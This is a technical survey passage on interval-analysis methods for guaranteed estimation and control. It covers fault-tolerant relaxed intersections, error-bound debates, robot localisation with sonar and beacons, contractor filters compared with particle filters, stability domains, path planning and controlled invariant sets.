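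### Tolerating a few wrong readings

If a sensor sometimes fails, one can use the relaxed intersection from the previous section. Let Sᵢ be the set of parameter vectors p that satisfy the bounds for measurement i. The ordinary acceptable set is the intersection of S₁, …, Sₘ. The q-relaxed intersection contains every p that belongs to at least m − q of these sets, so p may violate the bounds for up to q measurements.

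In the exponential example, the three sets are about [0.693, 1.204], [0.805, 1.151] and [0.170, 0.231]. With q = 1, a rate must lie in at least two of them. Only the first two overlap, so the result is [0.805, 1.151], the same as before the faulty reading. With q = 2, a rate needs to be in only one set, so the result is the union of [0.170, 0.231] and [0.693, 1.204].

One could compute the relaxed intersection by trying every way to leave out q measurements, but the number of ways quickly becomes enormous. Jaulin and Kieffer (2014), in *Guaranteed Nonlinear Estimation via Interval Analysis*, give an example with 143 distances from a robot's laser rangefinder and q = 16, for which there are about 6 × 10²⁰ ways. They avoid this by counting. For each box, a program tests every measurement separately:

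- If the box certainly satisfies at least m − q measurements, it is an inner box.
- If it certainly violates more than q, it is an outer box.
- Otherwise, it is undecided.

For example, [0.875, 1] satisfies the first two readings but violates the third, so it is an inner box for q = 1. According to Jaulin and Kieffer, finding the set for q = 1 takes about as much computation as finding the ordinary acceptable set.

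Relaxed intersections also work with separators. A point is outside the q-relaxed intersection if it violates at least q + 1 measurements. The complement is therefore a relaxed intersection of the complements of the Sᵢ, with m − q − 1 violations allowed.

The relaxed set certainly contains the true parameters if at most q measurements violate their bounds. The user chooses q and can use probabilities to do so. In another example from Jaulin and Kieffer, a robot measures its distance to three beacons, and each interval contains the true distance with probability 0.9. If the errors are independent, the probability that the set contains the true position is at least 72.9% for q = 0, 97.2% for q = 1 and 99.9% for q = 2. The set becomes larger with each increase in q.

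Increasing q only until the set is nonempty can give a set that excludes the true parameter value. With the third reading in [0.07, 0.09], the set is already nonempty at q = 0, so the user would stop there, even though the set excludes the true rate of 1. Setting q = 1 gives [0.803, 1.151], which contains the true rate.

### The dispute over error bounds

Critics of the set-based approach object that its guarantee holds only if the assumed error bounds are correct. The approach also ignores how likely each error is, treating an error just inside the bound as fully acceptable and one just outside as impossible. For example, if a constant is measured 100 times with independent errors spread uniformly over [−1, 1], the acceptable set runs from the largest reading minus the assumed bound to the smallest reading plus the assumed bound, so its width depends directly on that bound.

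| Assumed error bound | Typical width of the acceptable set |
|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.04 |
| 2 (too large) | 2.04 |
| 0.9 (too small) | almost always empty |

The usual 95% confidence interval around the average is about 0.23 wide and does not require an error bound. With the correct bound, the acceptable set is almost six times narrower and is certain to contain the constant. But doubling the bound makes the set nine times wider than the confidence interval, and further measurements cannot reduce its width below 2.

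Experiments on models that are linear in their parameters also show that the better method depends on what is known in advance. *Uncertainty Quantification of Set-Membership Estimation in Control and Perception* (2023) compares regions meant to contain the parameters of a simple dynamical system with probability at least 80%. The set-based regions were usually much smaller than an ellipse based on least squares. The ellipse was smaller only when the noise was large and a precise limit on the size of the parameters was available, which is often unrealistic. However, the set-based method required a bound on the noise that holds at least with high probability.

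The set-based approach has the advantage of not assuming independent errors. Suppose a sensor always reads 0.5 too high and makes no other error. The average of 100 readings is then wrong by 0.5 but appears perfectly precise. With an error bound of 1, the acceptable set is 2 wide and contains the true value. This width is justified because a constant offset cannot be detected from the readings alone.

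### Regions that hold with a stated probability

Jaulin and Walter already had one answer to the objection in 1993, for Bayesian estimation. This starts with a probability density for the parameters (the prior) and uses the data to update it to a posterior density. They looked for the smallest region with posterior probability α, which consists of all p where the posterior density is at least some threshold s. SIVIA cannot find this region directly, because s is unknown. They therefore bracket both s and the region:

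1. Divide the search box into boxes and use interval analysis to find a lower and an upper bound for the density on each.
2. Sort the boxes by decreasing lower bound and add up their posterior probabilities until the total exceeds α. The lower bound of the last box added is a lower limit for s.
3. Use the upper bounds in a similar way to find an upper limit for s.
4. Accept every box on which the density is at least the upper limit for s, and reject every box on which it is at most the lower limit.
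5. Bisect the box with the largest posterior probability and repeat until the outer approximation has a probability close enough to α.

For example, for a density proportional to exp(−p²/2) and α = 0.95, Jaulin and Kieffer calculate that the region is [−1.96, 1.96] and that s is about 0.1465. Dividing [−4, 4] into intervals of length 0.5 bounds s between 0.135 and 0.607. The inner approximation is [−1, 1] and the outer is [−2, 2].

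The procedure requires the posterior probability of every box, which is hard to compute for complicated models. Nicola and Jaulin write in *Guaranteed nonlinear parameter estimation with additive Gaussian noise* that interval methods for such Bayesian regions typically handle fewer than three parameters and fewer than ten measurements.

Nicola and Jaulin's method is for independent Gaussian errors. These have no upper limit, so with enough measurements some error will exceed any fixed bound. For example, the probability that 1,000 such errors all stay within three standard deviations is about 7%. Nicola and Jaulin therefore choose a set of error vectors that has probability η and invert it with interval methods. The resulting region contains the true parameters with probability η even if the model is nonlinear, whereas the usual confidence ellipse relies on a linear approximation with no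 known bound on its error.

They compared three sets of error vectors: a sphere, the smallest cube with the same probability, and the box around the sphere. The sphere limits the sum of the squared errors, so inverting it gives all the parameters for which the least squares criterion is below a threshold. The other two limit each error separately. The next table shows all three sets applied to the measurement of a constant, with 1,000 readings, a standard deviation of 1 and η = 0.99.

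| Method | Condition on the errors | Typical half-width of the region |
|---|---|---|
| Usual 99% interval around the average | none | 0.08 |
| Sphere | sum of squares at most 1,107 | 0.33 |
| Smallest cube | each at most 4.42 | 1.2 |
| Box around the sphere | each at most 33.3 | 30 |

In this linear problem the usual interval is exact and by far the narrowest. The new regions are meant for nonlinear models, where no formula gives an exact interval. Nicola and Jaulin tried them on the model 20·exp(−p₁t) − 8·exp(−p₂t) with 1,000 simulated measurements. The sphere gave the most precise region, which had two separate parts that a single ellipse could not represent. Computing it took 89 seconds on a laptop, compared with 6 seconds for the cube and 1 second for the box around the sphere. The edge of the region was still quite thick, because the parameters occur many times in the sum of squares.

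The probability η applies before one sees the data. In the example of the constant, the half-width of the sphere's region is √((1107 − R)/1000), where R is the sum of squared errors around the average. R is typically about 999. If it is 1100 instead, the half-width falls from 0.33 to 0.08, and above 1107 the region is empty. A poor fit can therefore make the estimate look precise, as the faulty reading did in the exponential example.

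According to Jaulin and Kieffer, two methods by Campi and colleagues require only that the model be correct for some p and that the errors be independent and symmetrically distributed around zero, though not necessarily Gaussian. The probability that the confidence region contains the true parameters is then exact for any number of measurements. The region consists of the parameters that pass enough of a series of tests, so interval analysis can bracket it by counting the tests passed, as with the relaxed intersection. *Finite Sample Analysis of Distribution-Free Confidence Ellipsoids for Linear Regression* (2024) compares ellipsoids from one of these methods, sign-perturbed sums, with a set-membership region, using noise from a mixture of Gaussians that changed over time. For larger samples, even the theoretical upper limit on the size of the ellipsoids was smaller than the set-membership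 region.

Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bounded Noise*, keep the set-based approach but replace the bound on each error with a bound on the errors' overall variance. For models that are linear in the parameters, their method gives a set that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability. They prove that this set shrinks to the true parameters as data accumulate, provided that the data are informative enough and the assumed variance is correct. If the assumed variance is too large, the set may never shrink to a point, and if it is too small, the set eventually becomes empty.

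## State estimation and robot localisation

The parameters in the previous section were constant, so every measurement restricted the same unknown vector. A moving robot is harder to deal with, because a distance measured a minute ago refers to a place the robot has since left. State estimation is the problem of tracking such changing quantities. The state x is a vector with everything needed to predict the next moment, such as a vehicle's position, heading and speed. In discrete time, the model is

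xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, wₖ) and yₖ = h(xₖ) + vₖ.

The function f describes the motion and w is a disturbance, such as wheel slip. The measurement y is the ideal reading h(x) plus an error v. The values of w and v are unknown, but each lies in a known box.

Kieffer, Jaulin and Walter (2002), in *Guaranteed recursive non-linear state bounding using interval analysis*, presented an estimator that computes a subpaving certain to contain the state after each measurement. To their knowledge, it was the first to do so for nonlinear models with both disturbances and measurement errors. If Xₖ is the current set, each round has two steps:

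1. Prediction: push every state in Xₖ through f with every possible disturbance. The results form the predicted set X⁺.
2. Correction: subtract the possible errors from the new reading, which gives a box Y of possible ideal readings. The new set is Xₖ₊₁ = X⁺ ∩ h⁻¹(Y).

If one could compute these sets exactly, Xₖ would be the smallest set that certainly contains the state, given the data so far. Correction is set inversion, so SIVIA can perform it, using the predicted subpaving as the search region. SIVIA cannot directly perform prediction, which requires the image of a set rather than a preimage.

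### Why images are harder than preimages

To test whether x is in the preimage of Y, one evaluates f(x) and checks whether the result is in Y. To test whether y is in the image of X, one checks whether f(x) = y has a solution in X.

Kieffer and colleagues use the function

f(x₁, x₂) = ((x₁ − 1)² − 1 + x₂, −x₁² + (x₂ − 1)²)

as an example. The point (1.5, 2) goes to (1.25, −1.25), so a few operations show whether it is in a given preimage. But to find out whether (0, 0) is in the image of X, one has to solve two equations. Eliminating x₂ leaves an equation of degree four, with the real solutions x₁ ≈ 0.382 and x₁ ≈ 2.618. The corresponding points are (0.382, 0.618) and (2.618, −1.618), and (0, 0) is in the image if X contains at least one of them. With more variables, there is usually no such shortcut.

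Inclusion functions can prove that a box lies inside a preimage, but not that one lies inside an image, because F([x]) may contain points that are not outputs. The estimator therefore computes only an outer approximation of the set of possible states.

### ImageSp

The algorithm for images is called ImageSp. Given a subpaving X and a tolerance ε, it works in three steps:

1. Mincing: cut every box of X until all the pieces are narrower than ε.
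2. Evaluation: compute F for each piece and put the resulting boxes on a list.
3. Regularisation: build a regular subpaving that covers the list. Starting from a box that contains all the results, discard a box if it meets nothing on the list. Keep it if a single box on the list covers it or if it is narrower than ε. Otherwise, bisect it and repeat.

The third step is needed because the boxes on the list overlap and do not fit into a binary tree. It amounts to running SIVIA with the identity function and the list as Y.

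For example, let f rotate the plane by 45° and let X be the square [−1, 1]². The image is a tilted square of area 4, but a single evaluation gives an upright square of area 8. Mincing X into 4, 16 and 64 squares reduces the covered area to 6, 5 and 4.5. Halving the excess takes four times as many boxes here, and generally 2ⁿ times as many in n dimensions. This factor is larger than SIVIA's, which is usually 2ⁿ⁻¹, because ImageSp has to mince the interior of X as finely as the edge.

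Disturbances make this worse, because ImageSp has to mince them along with the state. Mincing a box with three state variables and sides of length 1 into pieces of width 1/64 produces 262,144 boxes. Adding one disturbance with the same range raises the number to almost 17 million. Kieffer and colleagues described ImageSp as preliminary, and wrote that practical versions give up some precision to keep the number of boxes manageable, without losing the guarantee.

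SIVIA can also do the prediction if f is invertible and the disturbances are negligible. A state x is then in the predicted set exactly when f⁻¹(x) is in Xₖ, so the predicted set is the preimage of Xₖ under f⁻¹. For many physical models, computing f⁻¹ only requires running the model backwards in time.

### How errors accumulate

Each subpaving is slightly too large, and the next prediction carries the excess forward. Kieffer and colleagues show this effect by computing the image of a set under the function above and then the preimage of the result, with ε = 0.1. The final subpaving contains the original set, slightly enlarged, and other pieces that appear because different inputs can have the same output.

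To bound the growth of the error over many steps, let K ≥ 1 be a number such that f never increases the distance between two sets more than K-fold. Suppose that the current subpaving is within a Hausdorff distance η of the exact set. After prediction, this error can contribute up to Kη. Kieffer and colleagues choose ε small enough for ImageSp and SIVIA to add at most Kη each, so the total is at most 3Kη. Ending with an error of at most η after k steps therefore requires an initial error of at most η/(3K)ᵏ. Even with K = 1, 24 steps require an initial precision about 3 × 10¹¹ times finer than the final one. The argument proves that any precision is possible in principle, but the required initial precision soon becomes too fine for any computer to achieve.

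The proof also assumes that intersecting each of two sets with the same preimage never increases the distance between them, which is not always true. Suppose that the exact predicted set is [0, 0.9], that its outer approximation is [0, 1], and that the measurement allows [0, 0.1] and [0.95, 2]. The exact corrected set is [0, 0.1], but the approximation also keeps [0.95, 1]. The error has risen from 0.1 to 0.9, although K = 1 and neither algorithm has added any error of its own, so 3K is not a valid bound on the error's growth per step. A smaller ε would remove the extra piece, and as long as the exact set is not empty, the estimate still converges to it at every fixed step as ε goes to zero.

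Measurements often remove much of the accumulated excess. Kieffer and colleagues tested the estimator on a simulated ball that loses between 10% and 25% of its energy at each bounce on the floor. The initial height was between 3 and 6 metres, and the initial speed was at most 3 metres per second, up or down. The estimator received the height every 0.1 seconds, accurate to within 10 centimetres. After one second, the subpaving had two separate parts, because the ball could still be falling at about 10 metres per second or already be rising at 8 or 9. Averaging the two velocities would give a value close to zero, which is wrong in both cases.

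### Two beacons and two possible positions

The same ambiguity arises when a robot measures only distances. Let there be beacons at (0, 0) and (3, 0), and suppose that the robot's distance from each is between 2 and 3. Its position satisfies

4 ≤ x₁² + x₂² ≤ 9 and 4 ≤ (x₁ − 3)² + x₂² ≤ 9.

Subtracting one squared distance from the other gives 6x₁ − 9, which must lie between −5 and 5, so x₁ is between 2/3 and 7/3. The possible positions form two curved diamonds, each with an area of about 1.05. One has x₂ between about 1.32 and 2.60, and the other is its mirror image below the line through the beacons.

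SIVIA finds both. On the box [1.25, 1.75] × [1.75, 2.25], both squared distances are in [4.625, 8.125], so this box and its mirror image are inner boxes. The box [1.25, 1.75] × [−0.5, 0.5], which lies between the beacons, is an outer box because both squared distances there are at most 3.3125.

The smallest ellipse around both regions has an area of about 9.9, but the possible positions fill only 2.1 of it. The ellipse's centre, (1.5, 0), is a poor estimate of the robot's position. It is inconsistent with both measurements because it is only 1.5 from each beacon.

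Calafiore (2026), in *Set-Membership Localization via Range Measurements*, accepts this loss in exchange for speed. He also subtracts pairs of squared distances to get linear inequalities, then intersects the resulting polytope with a ball around each beacon. This convex set contains every possible position, and efficient convex optimisation finds a box or ellipsoid around it in any dimension. In the two-beacon example, the convex set has an area of 7.6 and includes the whole gap. The method is more suitable when there are enough beacons to rule out mirror images. Calafiore suggests using the result as the starting set for methods that track a moving object.

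Movement can also resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the robot is really at (1.5, 2) and moves up by between 0.9 and 1.1. Prediction moves the box around the lower region to [0.66, 2.34] × [−1.70, −0.22]. If the next measurement puts the distance from the first beacon between 3 and 4, correction discards this box, since none of its points is more than 2.9 from that beacon. If the robot moved parallel to the line through the beacons instead, the two regions would remain mirror images, and further distance measurements from these beacons could not distinguish them.

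### A robot with 24 sonars

In *Robust autonomous robot localization using interval analysis*, Kieffer, Jaulin and colleagues (2000) located a simulated robot in a room with a known map. The unknowns were the robot's two coordinates and its heading. Its 24 ultrasonic sensors had the characteristics of those on a real robot, each with a distance accuracy of 2%. The search box covered 24 by 24 metres and every heading.

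Conventional methods first have to decide which wall each echo came from, but Kieffer and colleagues avoided this step. For a given position and heading, their program computes the distance from each sensor to the nearest wall in the cone where the sensor sends its sound. The position and heading are possible if these distances agree with the readings of all 24 sensors. SIVIA gets its two tests by applying this condition to boxes of positions and headings.

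In the first simulation, the basic version took 97 seconds on a 233 MHz Pentium. Two changes reduced this to 11 seconds. The program first rejected boxes where a reading would put the obstacle outside the room. It also recorded which sensors' tests a large box had already settled, so it did not repeat them for the smaller boxes inside it. In a second simulation, the robot was in a part of the room with local symmetries. After 19 seconds, the program returned two separate sets of positions and headings, both of which fit all the readings.

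The third simulation used an outdated map that showed one pillar in its old position and omitted a new one. Two sensors also gave twice the true distance. In total, six of the 24 readings were wrong. The program used the relaxed intersection and raised q, the number of wrong readings it tolerated, until the set was no longer empty.

| q | Size of the box around the result | Range of headings | Total time so far |
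|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | empty | empty | 166 s |
| 6 | 0.27 m × 0.30 m | 0.12 rad (7°) | 249 s |
| 8 | 0.34 m × 0.34 m | 0.12 rad (7°) | 519 s |
| 10 | 0.41 m × 0.38 m | 0.15 rad (9°) | 1,126 s |

All the nonempty sets contained the true position and heading. Tolerating four more wrong readings than necessary enlarged the box moderately but more than quadrupled the total time, because boxes became harder to reject. These simulations searched the whole room for a stationary robot. Kieffer and colleagues expected tracking to be fast enough for real time, since the predicted set is much smaller than the room.

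### A mine hunter in Douarnenez Bay

Meizel, Lévêque and colleagues were, according to Jaulin, the first to locate an actual robot with interval methods, in *Initial Localization by Set Inversion* (2002). Jaulin's own experiment, described in *A Nonlinear Set Membership Approach for the Localization and Map Building* (2009), was much larger. The Redermor, a 3.8-tonne underwater robot that searches for mines, spent 100 minutes in a bay in Brittany. Jaulin wanted to reconstruct its path and locate six mines at the same time, a problem called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM).

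GPS gave the robot's position to within 2.5 metres, but only at the start and the end, when the robot was at the surface. In between, the robot measured its speed to within 0.4% plus 4 millimetres per second, its heading to within 0.3°, and its depth. After the mission, a human operator made 12 detections of the mines in the sonar images and measured the distance for each to within 1 metre.

The robot recorded its data every 0.1 seconds, so Jaulin had 60,000 unknown positions with three coordinates each, and 18 more coordinates for the mines. Paving a space with 180,018 dimensions is impossible, so he used only contractors, without bisection. They passed information through 300,000 equations, ten times forward and ten times backward. This took less than 30 seconds on a Pentium III, or 55 seconds with outward rounding.

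The resulting boxes located the robot and the mines to within 30 metres at all times. Without the sonar detections, the estimated position would have drifted by about 100 metres per hour. The mines' positions agreed with the GPS measurements the team took when dropping them. The results also showed when each mine should have been visible to the sonar, so the operator could look again for missed detections. Any new detection would make the boxes smaller.

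Because Jaulin used no bisection, the boxes may be larger than necessary. The boxes for different moments also don't show which positions belong to the same path. The computation was fast partly because it took place after the mission, when later measurements could narrow down earlier positions. A robot that needs its position during the mission can use only the measurements taken so far.

Wrong readings are a more serious problem. According to *A Set Approach to the Simultaneous Localization and Map Building*, a wrong reading may go unnoticed even if it makes the equations impossible to satisfy. The contractors may still return narrow intervals that look like an accurate guaranteed result. A more powerful algorithm, such as one that also bisects, might prove that there is no solution. Jaulin (2009), in *Robust set-membership state estimation; application to underwater robotics*, therefore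 proposed an estimator that tolerates a limited number of wrong readings within any time window.

### Kalman and particle filters

Most robots use probabilistic estimators, which also alternate prediction and correction. A Kalman filter stores a mean state and a covariance matrix, which describes an ellipsoid of uncertainty around the mean. For linear models with Gaussian noise, the mean and covariance describe the probability distribution exactly. For nonlinear models, the extended Kalman filter replaces f and h with linear approximations around the current estimate. Jaulin and colleagues object that these approximations are valid only locally and that the covariance matrix then has no clear statistical meaning.

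Linearisation can still work well. For the Redermor, Jaulin also ran a Kalman smoother, which uses both earlier and later data. He had to treat the measured angles as exact and linearise the sonar equation, but the results were accurate and agreed with those of the interval method. He considers probabilistic methods better for finding the most likely path and interval methods better for enclosing all possible paths.

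A particle filter represents the probabilities with many sample states. It moves each one with a random disturbance and weights it by how well it fits the new measurement. From time to time, it copies samples with large weights and drops those with small weights. The samples can form several clusters, so a particle filter can represent both regions in the two-beacon example. But if few samples are in the correct region, the filter may drop them all and may never find that region again.

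| Method | What it stores | Guarantee | Computation per step, for n state variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | average and covariance matrix | exact probabilities for linear models with Gaussian noise | about n³ operations |
| Particle filter | weighted sample states | none with finitely many samples | proportional to the number of samples |
| Subpaving estimator | union of boxes | contains the state if the error bounds hold | exponential in n |
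| Contractors without bisection | one box for each moment | contains the state if the error bounds hold | almost proportional to n for the Redermor |

Other guaranteed methods also keep a single box at each step. For example, in *Tight Remainder-Form Decomposition Functions with Applications to Constrained Reachability*, Khajenejad and Yong (2021) bound f by splitting it into an increasing and a decreasing part. After a measurement, they shrink the box with their own set inversion algorithm instead of SIVIA. Keeping a single box avoids the exponential growth, but in the two-beacon example that box would again include the gap.

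### Contractor filters

Rohou (2026), in *Contractor Filters*, avoids ImageSp by treating prediction as set inversion even when the motion is uncertain. To test whether the robot could now be in a given box, the program uses a guaranteed enclosure of the motion backwards in time to find where the robot could have been at the last measurement. It then applies the contractor for that earlier moment and uses the result to shrink the present box.

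The filter stores a chain of contractors instead of a set of states, so it does not have to enclose the states in new boxes after every step. The chain grows with each measurement and becomes slow to evaluate, so from time to time the filter paves the current set and replaces the old part of the chain with this subpaving.

To tolerate wrong readings, the filter has to keep several past measurements and move each one forward to the present, which loses some information. Suppose a robot on a line moves by an unknown distance between 0 and 1. If one measurement puts the starting point at 0 and another at 0.5, they contradict each other. But moving them forward separately gives [0, 1] and [0.5, 1.5], which overlap because the calculation allows a different movement for each measurement, although the robot made only one. The result is still guaranteed, but it can be larger than necessary.

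Rohou compared his contractor filter with a particle filter in simulations. In one test, the robot received its distance from a single beacon every 10 seconds and started anywhere in a square 700 metres wide. In two others, it measured the height of the terrain below it every second and had a map of a square 60 metres wide. The second terrain had repeated features, so several places fitted the readings for a long time. One reading in eight was badly wrong, and the contractor filter tolerated two wrong readings in any ten.

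Rohou also added a systematic error to the other data, up to half of the assumed error bound. He counted a run of the particle filter as successful if at least one of its 100,000 samples was always within 5 metres of the true position in the beacon test, or within 3 metres in the terrain tests. A run of the contractor filter was successful if the subpaving contained the true state at every measurement. There were 100 runs for each setting.

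| Test | Systematic error, as a share of the bound | Successful runs, particle filter | Successful runs, contractor filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One beacon | 0, 15, 35, 50% | 99, 61, 0, 0% | 100% |
| Distinctive terrain | 0, 10, 20, 30% | 95, 87, 82, 66% | 100% |
| Repetitive terrain | 0, 10, 20, 30% | 52, 43, 36, 29% | 100% |

The contractor filter's perfect score follows from the design of the simulations. Apart from the wrong readings that the filter was set up to tolerate, every error stayed within its bounds, so a correct program could not fail. The particle filter assumed that errors average zero, and the systematic error violated that assumption. Rohou notes that other particle filters estimate such errors and correct for them. But the particle filter also lost the true position in almost half of the runs on the repetitive terrain with no systematic error. Doubling the number of samples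 from 50,000 to 100,000 had raised its success rate there only from 39% to 52%.

A subpaving that contains the true position can still be too large to be useful. On the repetitive terrain, the final subpaving covered about 30 square metres with 0.5 seconds of computation for each paving, and less than 1 square metre with a full second. The formula for the terrain contains each coordinate several times, so the contractors were weak on large boxes and the program had to bisect many of them. In one run on this terrain, the contractor filter took 36 seconds in total and a particle filter with 200,000 samples took 31.

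## Control and planning: stable, safe and reachable regions

In estimation, the goal is to find the true values of the unknowns, whereas in control an engineer chooses some of the unknowns, such as controller settings, and needs to know which choices work. The set of these choices is often a preimage too.

### Stability domains

A linear system is asymptotically stable if it always returns to rest after a disturbance. This is the case exactly when every root of its characteristic polynomial, a polynomial in a variable s, has a negative real part. The Routh test checks this without computing the roots. One arranges the coefficients in a table, and the system is stable if and only if all entries in the first column have the same sign. For the polynomial s³ + a₂s² + a₁s + a₀, the column is 1, a₂, (a₂a₁ − a₀)/a₂, a₀, so the conditions are

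a₂ > 0, a₀ > 0 and a₂a₁ > a₀.

If the coefficients depend on a parameter vector p, these become inequalities in p, and SIVIA can bracket the set of stable parameters. Walter and Jaulin (1994) introduced this method in *Guaranteed characterization of stability domains via set inversion* and noted that it extends to controllers that must stabilise a whole class of models. The coefficients can be any computable functions of p, whereas Kharitonov's theorem, the classical result on uncertain polynomials, assumes that each coefficient varies independently within an interval.

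Goubault and colleagues use an example in which a controller has two settings, v and w, and the polynomial is

s³ + vs² + (w − 5v − 13)s + w.

The conditions are v > 0, w > 0 and (v − 1)w − 5v² − 13v > 0. In the search box [2, 10] × [40, 50], only the last one matters. Its natural inclusion function classifies some boxes immediately:

- [3, 3.25] × [49, 50] gives [98, 112.5] − [45, 52.8] − [39, 42.3], or about [2.9, 28.5], so it is an inner box.
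- [8, 9] × [40, 50] gives [280, 400] − [320, 405] − [104, 117] = [−242, −24], so it is an outer box.
- [3, 3.25] × [41, 43] gives about [−13.1, 12.8], so it is undecided. The edge of the stable region passes through it at v = 3, w = 42.

As a check, solving the inequality for w gives w > 5(v − 1) + 23 + 18/(v − 1). The right side is never below 41.97, so no v works if w is smaller than that. The stable region fills about 24% of the search box. Goubault and colleagues paved the box in 25 milliseconds at ε = 0.1, leaving 1.3% of it undecided. They also replaced the number 13 with an uncertain quantity between 12.5 and 13.5 and required stability for every value. This computation took about the same time. Since v is positive, 13.5 is the hardest case, and at v = 3 it raises the limit for w from 42 to 42.75.

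Interval analysis can also test whether every parameter vector consistent with a set of data lies in the stability domain. Jaulin and Burger did this for a discrete-time model with two parameters and five simulated measurements. For an error bound of 0.302, their inclusion algorithm proved in 7.2 seconds that all such vectors make the model stable. For a bound of 0.303, it found a counterexample, (2.305, 1.188), which fits the data but makes the model unstable. With 20 measurements, the proof at 0.302 needed 999 boxes instead of 2,455, because the additional data shrank the set of possible parameters.

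### Planning a path

A configuration is a vector that fixes the position of every part of a robot or other object. For a rigid object in the plane, it has three components, two for the position and one for the angle. To avoid collisions, the object must follow a path inside the set X of collision-free configurations. Jaulin's *Path planning using intervals and graphs* (2001) brackets X with subpavings, then uses graph algorithms to find a short path. His example is a polygon that must move past obstacles made of line segments. *Path Planning*, a documentation page for the numerical software GNU Octave, reduces the problem to two parameters by letting the polygon only slide sideways and turn about one corner.

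In the graph, each inner box is a node, and an edge joins any two boxes that touch. A straight line between two points of a box stays in the box, so a chain of touching inner boxes from the start to the goal gives a path of straight segments. Every point on this path is proved to be collision-free.

The quarter ring from the SIVIA example shows how this works. Suppose that a point has to travel inside the ring from (0, 2.25) to (2.25, 0). At ε = 1 there are no inner boxes, so the graph is empty. At ε = 0.5 the inner boxes contain the path

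(0, 2.25) → (1.5, 2) → (2, 1.5) → (2.25, 0).

It passes through two points where boxes meet only at a corner. A program that joins only boxes that share a side would find a path at ε = 0.25.

The outer approximation can prove that there is no path. Suppose that a robot must always stay at a distance between 2 and 3 from each of two beacons, at (0, 0) and (3, 0). As the previous section showed, the allowed positions form two separate regions, one above the line through the beacons and one below it. Both regions lie in the search box [0, 3] × [−3, 3]. Every point of [0, 1.5] × [−0.75, 0.75] is within 1.68 of the first beacon, and every point of [1.5, 3] × [−0.75, 0.75] is within 1.68 of the second, so interval tests reject both boxes. Together these boxes form a barrier across the full width of the search box, so the robot cannot cross from one region to the other.

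Most planners that sample configurations at random cannot prove that no path exists. Wang and colleagues (2015) report that the roboticist J.-C. Latombe, in a 2011 talk, called this the major open problem of sampling methods, because the planners have no criterion for stopping when there is no path. In practice, users set a time limit.

A paving can also fail to settle whether a path exists. If the outer approximation connects the start to the goal but the inner approximation does not, X may contain a passage too narrow for the current boxes, and one has to reduce ε. If two parts of X touch at a single point, a path exists, but the inner boxes may never connect and the outer approximation never separates. Proving that all of X is connected is harder, because a boundary box may contain a small separate piece. *Using interval arithmetic to prove that a set is path-connected* (Delanoue, Jaulin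 and Cottenceau, 2006) addresses that problem.

### Predecessors and invariant sets

A path planner of this kind assumes that the object can move in any direction. A car or a pendulum cannot, because its next state depends on its present state and on a limited control input. Let the model be xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), with each input u in a set U. The predecessor of a set Ω is the set of states from which some input leads into Ω in one step:

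Pre(Ω) = {x : f(x, u) ∈ Ω for some u in U}.

With finitely many inputs, Pre(Ω) is the union of one preimage for each input, so SIVIA can bracket it. A box is an inner box if the enclosure of its image under at least one input lies in Ω, and an outer box if the enclosures under all inputs are disjoint from Ω.

A set Ω is controlled invariant if Ω ⊆ Pre(Ω). From any state in such a set, some input keeps the machine's next state in the set, so the machine can stay there forever. An engineer wants the largest controlled invariant set inside the region where the machine operates safely, because it contains every state from which the machine can stay safe forever. The definitions are the same if f is a neural network or contains one as its controller.

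The standard way to find the largest set goes back to Dimitri Bertsekas in 1972. Start with X₀ = Ω and repeatedly remove the states that cannot stay:

Xₖ₊₁ = Pre(Xₖ) ∩ Xₖ.

The set Xₖ contains the states that can remain in Ω for k steps. If Ω is closed and bounded and there are finitely many inputs, the limit of these sets is the largest controlled invariant set. However, the iteration may never end, and nobody can compute Pre exactly for most nonlinear models. Li and Liu (2016) solve both problems in *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* by running the iteration on pavings. To their knowledge, this was the first use of interval analysis for the task.

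For example, let f(x, u) = 2x + u, where u is −0.5, 0 or 0.5, and let Ω = [−1, 1]. Without control, x doubles at every step. The largest controlled invariant set is [−0.5, 0.5], since the best input keeps x = 0.5 at 0.5 but moves any larger x further from 0. Every set in the iteration is an interval [−a, a], and the next table gives a for the exact iteration and for two versions on pavings whose smallest boxes have width 1/16. The inner version keeps only the inner boxes after each round, while the outer version also keeps the boundary boxes.

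| Round | Exact | Inner version | Outer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.8125 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.6875 |
| 3 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.53125 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.515625 | 0.5 | 0.625 |

The exact iteration approaches 0.5 without reaching it. Both versions that use pavings stop, because a paving has finitely many boxes and each round either removes some of them or changes nothing.

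The inner result proves invariance because the iteration stops only when a round changes nothing. Every box in the final set Y then has an input for which the enclosure of its next states lies in Y. That input takes every state in the box to a state in Y, and the same argument applies at each later step, so the state can be kept in Y indefinitely. If the run is interrupted after k rounds, the remaining boxes are guaranteed to stay in Ω for only k steps.

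The outer result instead proves that a state outside it cannot stay in Ω forever, whatever the inputs. This result need not be invariant. In the example, it contains 0.6, from which the best input leads to 0.7.

Li and Liu prove that the outer result converges to the largest controlled invariant set as ε goes to zero. Their guarantee for the inner result requires a margin. They call a set r-robustly controlled invariant if, from each of its states, some input leads to a point in the set and at least r from its edge. Let ρ be a Lipschitz constant of f, and suppose the inclusion function's enclosures are at most ρ times as wide as the boxes. If ρε ≤ r, the inner result contains every r-robustly controlled invariant set in Ω, so an empty result proves that no such set exists. In the example, ρ = 2 and ε = 1/16 give r = 1/8, and the largest 1/8-robust set is [−0.375, 0.375], which lies inside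 the computed set. Users rarely know r in advance, so Li and Liu suggest starting with a large ε and reducing it until the result is no longer empty.

This may never happen, for example if f rotates the plane about the origin. Every disc around the origin is then invariant, but points on its edge stay on its edge, so r = 0. Li and Liu note that their inner algorithm returns the empty set in this case. Reducing ε would not help unless the angle is a multiple of 90°, because a rotation preserves area and so would have to map an invariant union of boxes exactly onto itself, but the rotated boxes have slanted edges.

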